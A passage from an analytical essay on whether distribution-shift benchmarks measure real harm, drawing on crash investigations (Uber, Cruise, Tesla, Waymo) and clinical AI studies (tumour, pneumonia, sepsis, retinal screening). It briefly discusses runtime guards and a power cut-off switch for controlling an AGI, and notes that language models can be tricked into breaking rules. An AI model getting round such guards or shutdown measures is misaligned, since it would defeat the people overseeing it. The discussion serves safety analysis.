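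This limits how well the benchmarks can measure harm. A tumour detector's accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital is a poor guide to harm unless one also knows whether a pathologist checks every slide and what happens to a patient after a wrong result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a related criticism of the 2016 taxonomy. The paper matches three of the taxonomy's problems to real cases and examines aspects of each that current frameworks do not address adequately.

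However, Bloomfield and Rushby still treat component quality as relevant. They expect software to have some good qualities wherever it is used, just as they expect the metal in an aircraft part to be sound. A benchmark score is similar to a test of the metal. It can justify rejecting a bad component, but it cannot show that the whole system is safe.

Their account also qualifies Hendrycks's slogan. If engineers can give only weak assurance for a model, they can add a guard, a simpler and more strongly assured component that checks the model's behaviour as it runs. The system can then be safe even if the model is unreliable. But the guard needs some way to detect when conditions are outside what the model can handle. Koopman and Widen point out that older safety practice often left this judgement to a human operator, whereas a driverless vehicle must enforce its own operating limits. If it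 does so with a learned detector of unfamiliar conditions, the detector's performance under distribution shift becomes part of the case for the vehicle's safety.

The aviation record is no reason to expect incompetence to be rare in neural networks. Critics might cite it in their favour, since it seems to show machines causing disasters while meeting their requirements exactly. But aviation has few implementation failures because engineers check implementations slowly and expensively, relying on an understanding of how they work. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

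### When nobody can test the real conditions

The other objection is that the engineer's approach may not work at all for very capable AI. Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about existential risk, himself included, had made a serious mistake by rejecting safety practices from other fields. In 2022 he called for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, listing particular behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use.

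Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, answers him partly from experience. Byrnes spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and instruments for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He says these engineers knew exactly what the device should do and in what conditions, had a detailed model of how it worked, and compared the model's predictions with simulations and many physical tests.

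Byrnes thinks that AGI would violate the first requirement. He imagines a system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud-computing business in 1994, because the idea didn't exist, and the system would be valuable because it could do things that nobody had specified. But Byrnes also thinks that engineering practices of this kind are the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in new conditions. He concludes that researchers must find some equivalent for AGI, perhaps a specification of its motives, and that they are nowhere near having one.

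One commenter suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate on a single call to a language model, since car engineers don't have to solve every problem that cars cause. Byrnes replied that the comment had treated reliability and robustness as synonyms. He defined reliability as doing a specific thing consistently in a specific situation, and robustness as continuing to do it when the situation changes. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but 10% reliable, or completely unreliable, at high speed in cold rain. He is willing to believe that language models can become very reliable in this sense, but he regards them as much less robust and notes that nobody has made one that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

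Byrnes's distinction partly supports the benchmarks, because they test robustness in his sense and he says that "we desperately need" it. But it also exposes their weakness. The WILDS team could test a tumour detector on another hospital's slides because those slides existed, but nobody can collect samples from a world in which millions of AGIs are inventing new technologies. Byrnes argues that testing gradually stronger systems doesn't remove this problem, and that only a deep understanding of the system would justify extrapolating from the tests to the world. His objection is therefore strong for AGI but weak for a tumour detector or a car, because engineers can at least sample the conditions in which those work.

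Other commenters looked for engineering methods that need less foresight. One, drawing on Leveson's work, proposed specifying the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible, but not everything the system should do. Byrnes had already considered a similar idea, a list of prohibitions, and objected that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI would obey even "don't break the law". Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, observed that AI companies already write long and growing specifications for current systems, and that many people trust such trends more than abstract arguments about the future.

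A further suggestion was redundancy. If 99.9% of a data centre's AIs are well behaved, the commenter argued, engineers can treat the rest as they treat faulty parts and build a reliable whole from unreliable components. How well this works depends on whether the parts fail separately. Suppose, as an original illustration with invented numbers, that three AIs vote on each decision and each is wrong with probability p = 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

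3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003%

or about three times in a million. If one error in ten has a cause that affects all three at once, the majority is wrong about once in ten thousand decisions, and the improvement over a single AI falls from more than three hundredfold to about tenfold. Distribution shift is a likely common cause, because copies of one model have the same training data and the same gaps. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that agents built on the same base model may fail together.

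Anton Troynikov proposed applying reliability engineering to the parts of an AGI's surroundings that people understand, such as its supply of electricity and computing power. Engineers could build a very dependable switch that cuts the power to a data centre, even if they could not predict what the AGI inside would do. This switch is the simplest form of the guard used in conventional safety engineering. It makes the shutdown reliable, but somebody still has to notice a problem while cutting the power can still stop it.

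## Evidence from driving

Road crashes are a good test of the reply that harm from incompetence is a safety problem, because investigators can often separate what a car's sensors registered from what its software did. Most of the evidence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Their records leave little doubt that incompetent driving systems have hurt people, but give much weaker support to the claims that distribution shift was the cause or that benchmark testing would have revealed the problem beforehand.

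### A death in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account and reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

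Uber's system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian long enough to observe her speed.

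| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
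| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, with no room left to steer round; the system withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
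| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors registered the woman when she was about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to stop. But the system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

Its braking rules then made things worse. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would merely reduce the force of the impact.

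How much did the lost second matter? A rough calculation, which is not the NTSB's, gives some idea. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had braked at 7 m/s² throughout, starting from 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), it would have hit her at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or about 18 mph instead of 39. But under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that force, which was longer than the time left. The earlier mispredictions had already used up most of the chance to stop.

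Two other safeguards, the car's built-in Volvo collision warning and automatic braking, could have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also drove a standard car of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

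The other safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and didn't look up for five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

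The crash was mostly a failure of competence, but it is hard to show that distribution shift caused it. The NTSB's account does not describe Uber's training data, so we can't tell whether a person pushing a bicycle at night was unusual for the software. People crossing away from crosswalks were certainly not new to Uber, whose cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and whose operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians, but the designers had not given the system a way to account for them.

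A distribution-shift benchmark might have revealed the unstable labels, but one that scores a single picture at a time would have missed that the software discarded earlier positions, which is how the labelling problem led to a fatal misprediction. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. In the company's own simulation, a newer version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The new version differed in several ways, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from better recognition.

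### A blunder after the first impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Much of the public evidence about the crash comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, and Koopman (2024) notes that the published version of the investigation's technical analysis is redacted.

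According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The taxi slowed only marginally before hitting the pedestrian. Its system then failed to detect where she was, and was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's own position. As a result, the car dragged her 20 feet when it should have made an emergency stop. She survived with what Cruise called serious injury.

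A person thrown under a car by another car is a good example of the rare events that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted robustness research to cover. Distribution shift is therefore a plausible cause of the failure, though the published findings do not establish it. The failure was clearly one of competence, but none of the five main types of benchmark would have caught it, because they do not test whether a system can infer that someone is under the car or work out which part of the car has touched that person.

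The case also weakens one argument for the severity claim, because that argument relies on the assumption that an incompetent system has stopped working. Cruise's taxi could still drive, and it did so while its software had the woman's location wrong. It would have done less harm if it had shut down after the impact.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The state said one reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) listed several investigations still under way that January, including those by NHTSA and the US Department of Justice. General Motors shut down the robotaxi operations after the accident.

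### Cameras that cannot see well enough

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, with one death and one injury (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne material, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

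Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, so the true number may be higher.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which NHTSA (2026) estimated would cover 3.2 million vehicles. Neither a recall nor a closure appears to have followed by the end of November. That month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's assistance systems was said to be engaged. The federal records were redacted, and the report does not establish that the systems caused those crashes.

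The Tesla case is the closest match between a real failure and the existing benchmarks. Fog is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and Tesla's warning software is meant to do much the same thing as an out-of-distribution detector. Even so, "distribution shift" may not be quite the right diagnosis. NHTSA describes the conditions as common, so Tesla's training data could well have included them. Glare can also remove information from an image, and a different sensor might then help more than a more robust network, which cannot recover what the camera failed to record.

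### Robotaxis that saw the hazard

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed several recalls in 2025 and 2026. In some of the incidents that led to the recalls, its cars failed to recognise a hazard, and in others they detected one but responded incorrectly.

The school-bus recall is the most revealing. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars yielded to buses but sometimes moved off too early. The cars were designed not to obstruct certain vehicles, including school buses, so they drove past when the software calculated that they might be in the bus's way. This feature was not new, but the problem began only after an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no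 collisions.

One part of the software had started sending different predictions to another. Nothing on the road had changed, so this was not a distribution shift in the usual sense. The fault was partly in competence, since the system wrongly determined that the car was in the way. But the system also prioritized the wrong aim, and the car was able to stay where it was. This resembles goal misgeneralization, but it is unclear from the filing whether the system had learned its priorities or engineers had written them. If engineers wrote them, it was goal misspecification.

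Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents had occurred after the update. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives the number of cars covered as 2,895. The inquiry was still open in late November 2026.

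The flood recall shows the difference between perception and decision more clearly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected potentially impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

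In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs at construction zones and drove past them in six incidents. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the cars in the May incidents had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

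More Waymo cars entered closed lanes that autumn. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November and that the company then stopped using freeways across the US. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, while it was still working on a remedy, and said the new incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the recalled fleet at 4,488 vehicles.

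The other recall filed that day followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, says that the car stopped for an officer, lost sight of him behind passing traffic and then drove into another vehicle. If that account is right, the system stopped acting on something it had already observed, as it did in Tempe. Waymo completed the fix for the junction failure on 6 November. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

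In these cases, the known deaths and serious injuries involved poor perception or prediction, while the clearest example of a wrong priority, the school bus incidents, hurt nobody. The severity claim might lead one to expect the opposite, but it concerns the worst that a capable system could do, and a robotaxi with a mistaken rule about buses has very limited means of doing harm.

### Fewer crashes, for which reason?

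A list of failures does not show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injury. The Straits Times reports this as the company's own claim and gives neither the miles driven nor a margin of error, which readers would need to judge it.

The miles needed depend on how rare the outcome is. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 50 million miles would have 100 such crashes. If it has 20, its rate is 20% of the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 31%. That would be a clear improvement if the two groups drove on similar roads and reported crashes in the same way.

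Deaths are much harder to compare. If a fleet drives m miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3/m. After 50 million miles, that limit is six deaths per 100 million miles. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, the fleet's true rate could still be six times as high. It would take about 300 million miles without a death to rule out, at the same confidence level, that the fleet is worse than human drivers.

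Even a well-measured reduction in crashes would not show that the cars perceive the world more robustly. Waymo first responded to floods by restricting where and when its cars drive. For construction zones, it improved recognition but also changed the system's priorities, made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone and made it easier for remote staff to help. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two operators per car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and limited the cars to 25 mph. These measures can prevent crashes without making a neural network more accurate on unfamiliar data.

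A company may have a good safety record because it avoids the conditions that cause capability failures. Defenders of the benchmarks therefore cannot treat the record as proof that robustness research is working, nor can critics treat it as proof that capability failures have gone away.

### What a benchmark score would have predicted

A perception benchmark would have given no information about the flood, because the car had detected the water. It would have been more informative about Tesla's cameras, but a Tesla could have scored well and still had a poor warning system.

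A detector of bad visibility can seem accurate and still give mostly false warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that visibility is bad for 1% of driving time, and that the detector catches 90% of those moments but gives false alarms in 5% of clear ones. Correct warnings would cover 0.9% of driving time and false ones 4.95%, so about 85% of warnings would be false. Drivers would probably learn to ignore them, or engineers would make the detector less sensitive, causing it to miss more of the dangerous moments. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice when they delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

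AUROC, the usual score for out-of-distribution detection, does not account for the consequences of false alarms, how often bad conditions arise, or the timing of warnings. A detector that recognises a blinded camera half a second before a crash has classified the image correctly, but the driver has no time to react.

A test of the whole car can measure these things. Thatcham Research ran one after the fatal Tempe crash, reproducing it with a dummy. Uber had anticipated this situation before the crash. Its operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated people crossing away from a crosswalk. Sending the same dummies in front of a car under software control would have tested everything from detection to braking.

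## Evidence from medicine

In Tempe, investigators traced a death to a software error. Medical studies rarely establish such a link, because a doctor or nurse usually decides whether to act on the model's output. A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital without anyone acting on its mistakes. Even when a clinician acts on one and makes a wrong decision, such as withholding a treatment or making a needless referral, the patient may come to no harm. The reply that incompetence under distribution shift already hurts people needs evidence of injury, but most medical studies measure only accuracy.

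### One tumour detector, five hospitals

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, is an example of how researchers turn a real clinical shift into a benchmark. It contains 50 digitised slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches 96 pixels square. The model predicts whether the centre of each patch contains any tumour, and its score is the share of patches it gets right. The correct answers come from tumour outlines that pathologists drew by hand.

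| Source of the patches | Patches | Use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals, 30 slides | 302,436 | Training | |
| The same 30 slides | 33,560 | Test on familiar hospitals | 93.2% |
| Fourth hospital, 10 slides | 34,904 | Choosing settings and when to stop training | 84.9% |
| Fifth hospital, 10 slides | 85,054 | Final test | 70.3% |

Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when tested on patches from the fifth hospital, which the researchers picked because its patches looked the most different. At the fourth hospital, the drop was about eight points.

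To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to read, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides.

The scores also varied a lot by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the fifth hospital across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some of the resulting models did well everywhere, but nothing in the training or validation data reliably identified them. When the researchers chose settings by performance at the familiar hospitals instead of the fourth, average accuracy rose to 98.7% there and fell to 65.8% at the fifth. The fall is small relative to the variation between runs, but a developer who looked only at familiar hospitals would have had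 no warning of either the fall or the variation.

The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue. Three general-purpose training methods meant to make models less dependent on their training sites did no better than ordinary training and scored between 59.5% and 68.4%. Earlier researchers had closed the gap on a similar dataset by varying the stain colours in the training images. Koh and colleagues put such colour techniques on a separate leaderboard so that the main one would compare general methods. A hospital that wanted a safe tumour detector would probably start with the colour techniques.

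Camelyon17 shows only a drop in accuracy. Participants in the original challenge had to determine how far each patient's cancer had spread, which depends on more than one patch. The training and test data both included all five hospitals. No clinician used the patch-level predictions.

### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Differences between hospitals can also help a model get the right answer for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a patient with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. A model trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and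 NIH achieved an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Anyone who knew where an X-ray came from could make a good guess about whether it showed pneumonia. A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

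A rough calculation shows how much the hospital's identity is worth. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a program ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient and treats patients from the same hospital as tied. Counting a tie as half a success, it scores

AUROC = (0.92 × 0.80) + ½(0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86

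When Zech and colleagues tested such a program, which ignores the X-ray itself, it scored 0.861.

They then tested whether their network was exploiting this. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a new network on each. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how unevenly the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at those two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
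|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As a patient's hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network's scores rose at the hospitals it was trained on and fell in Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain because the data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score, 0.552 to 0.730, overlaps the one for the balanced sample.

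Much of the headline drop from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects an inflated initial score rather than a loss of skill at detecting pneumonia. When tested on each training hospital separately, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so it ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as patients within either training hospital. The pooled score of 0.931 was higher because it included comparisons between a patient from Mount Sinai and one from NIH, where the hospital cue helps most.

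Networks trained at one hospital gave mixed results at other hospitals. One trained at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana. Keeping a model at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network could always identify which of the two departments an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

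This study, too, shows only a drop in accuracy. The network was a research copy of CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia detector, and the researchers used old X-rays to simulate screening. Set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, it would have flagged 77% of the Indiana patients without pneumonia, compared with 29% at the training hospitals. That might have led to many wrong decisions in a real clinic, but this network was not used in any patient's care.

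*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten later models and reports that all of them still strongly represent the medical centre an image came from. These were pathology foundation models, which are large models trained on tissue images for use in many different tasks. The centre was easier to predict from them than the type of cancer. Their mistakes about cancer type were also related to the centre, because the models confused images with those of other cancers from the same centre.

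### Lost competence or a wrong goal?

The hospital shortcut can be read as a capability failure, because the model is meant to detect pneumonia and a test at an unfamiliar hospital shows that it does this less well there. It can also be read as a sign that the model learned a different target, roughly "pick out the patients from the hospital with more pneumonia". On this second reading, the model is skilled at the target it learned, much as the CoinRun agent was skilled at running to the right-hand wall.

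The second reading predicts which mistakes a model will make, so it is more than a play on words. A model that sorts images partly by where they come from should confuse different diseases from the same centre, as the pathology models did. But the pneumonia network could still detect some real signs of disease in Indiana, so it had probably learned a mixture of the two targets. The word "goal" also describes a classifier less fully than an agent, because a classifier takes no further steps towards its target. The evidence fits both readings, an example of how hard it is in general to separate the two failures.

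A test at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Zech and colleagues describe one that would keep working. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A model that had learned to detect tubes could score well at many hospitals, since they all use tubes, but it might miss a patient who had just arrived in the emergency department and had no tube yet. A benchmark like Camelyon17, which changes only the hospital, could give this model a high score. This supports the critics' measurement claim in a setting without game-playing agents.

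### A sepsis alarm in everyday use

The sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, comes closer to real clinical decisions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's first model, released in 2018, gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised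 alerts for 18% of hospitalizations, so only about one alert in eight was correct.

Distribution shift explains an unknown part of that gap. The Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from two US health agencies, whereas Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides define the onset of sepsis differently. A model can look worse at a new site because evaluators there define the outcome differently.

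The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the model's score may have come from the doctor's own judgment. As with the chest tubes, the cue would then work in the records but come too late to be useful. The Michigan researchers wrote that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", as Fierce Healthcare reports.

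These were real alerts in a working hospital, so they could have influenced treatment. But clinicians recognised many cases without the model's help, so a missed alert did not always mean a missed diagnosis. The published figures count alerts and do not show that anybody received the wrong treatment or died as a result.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. It also criticises most such studies for validating the models in only one way, for example by taking each patient's highest score instead of judging every prediction.

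Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Across sites, the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still relied on the old one.

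The improvement is real, but it isn't clear evidence of greater robustness, because every site tuned the new model on its own past patients before using it. Tuning reduces the shift instead of making the model robust to it, and the study cannot show how well an untuned copy would perform. Local tuning may well be the better remedy for a hospital, but a benchmark that scores a fixed model at an unseen site, as Camelyon17 does, would not measure its benefit.

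The sites still differed after tuning. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many more cases or received many more false alarms. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

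The accuracy figures also leave out some of the patients who fell ill fastest. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. And because the study counted sepsis only where clinicians had ordered antibiotics and cultures, an alert that prompted those orders could have caused its own prediction to be counted as correct. The share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

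A sepsis model's error could plausibly lead to a death by delaying treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. But the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues was not designed to measure deaths or other outcomes, so it can't show whether the old model harmed patients or the new one saves them.

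### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage early. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared a model with human graders on 25,326 retinal images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. A working clinic also produces photographs too poor to grade, so a test that excludes them misses part of the shift between the archive and the clinic.

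In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed a screening system in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. This kind of research is good at finding causes that an accuracy score would miss. It is less suited to measuring how much accuracy a model has lost, and interviews with nurses can't establish that patients went blind as a result.

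A larger trial in the national programme had more encouraging results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system gave its results during screening. It was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. As a precaution, regional retina specialists also read every image.

In the trial, 31.5% of patients were referred for further care. Some had signs of disease or poor eyesight, while others had images that nobody could grade. Referring patients with ungradable images is cautious, but those with healthy eyes make an unnecessary trip. A system can therefore avoid wrong diagnoses in unfamiliar conditions and still burden patients, and a benchmark containing only gradable images would not measure that burden.

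### Recalls and reported injuries

Device recalls offer broader but less precise evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls of AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were uncommon, tended to come soon after authorisation and mostly involved products that lacked clinical validation. MedTech Dive reported that 60 of 950 devices, or about 6%, had 182 recall events between them, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

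Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason for recalls. Such errors suggest incompetence but not necessarily distribution shift, since a programming mistake can produce wrong measurements at every hospital. A recall also doesn't show that a clinician acted on an error or that the error injured anyone.

The link with clinical validation is more relevant to the benchmarks. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, which covered 903 devices, also found more recalls among those missing information about clinical studies. A trial on real patients could reveal that a device fails in unfamiliar conditions. However, companies that skip trials may also be less careful in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate about three times as high, although the margin of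 error included no difference. Better robustness to new data would not obviously help with misuse.

There are direct claims of injury, but nobody has verified them. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described two lawsuits over TruDi, a surgical navigation system to which the manufacturer had added AI. Two patients who had strokes alleged that the AI contributed to their injuries, and according to one of the suits, the product had been safer without it. Reuters could not confirm the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, said the reports sent to the FDA show only that the system was in use during operations in which something went wrong.

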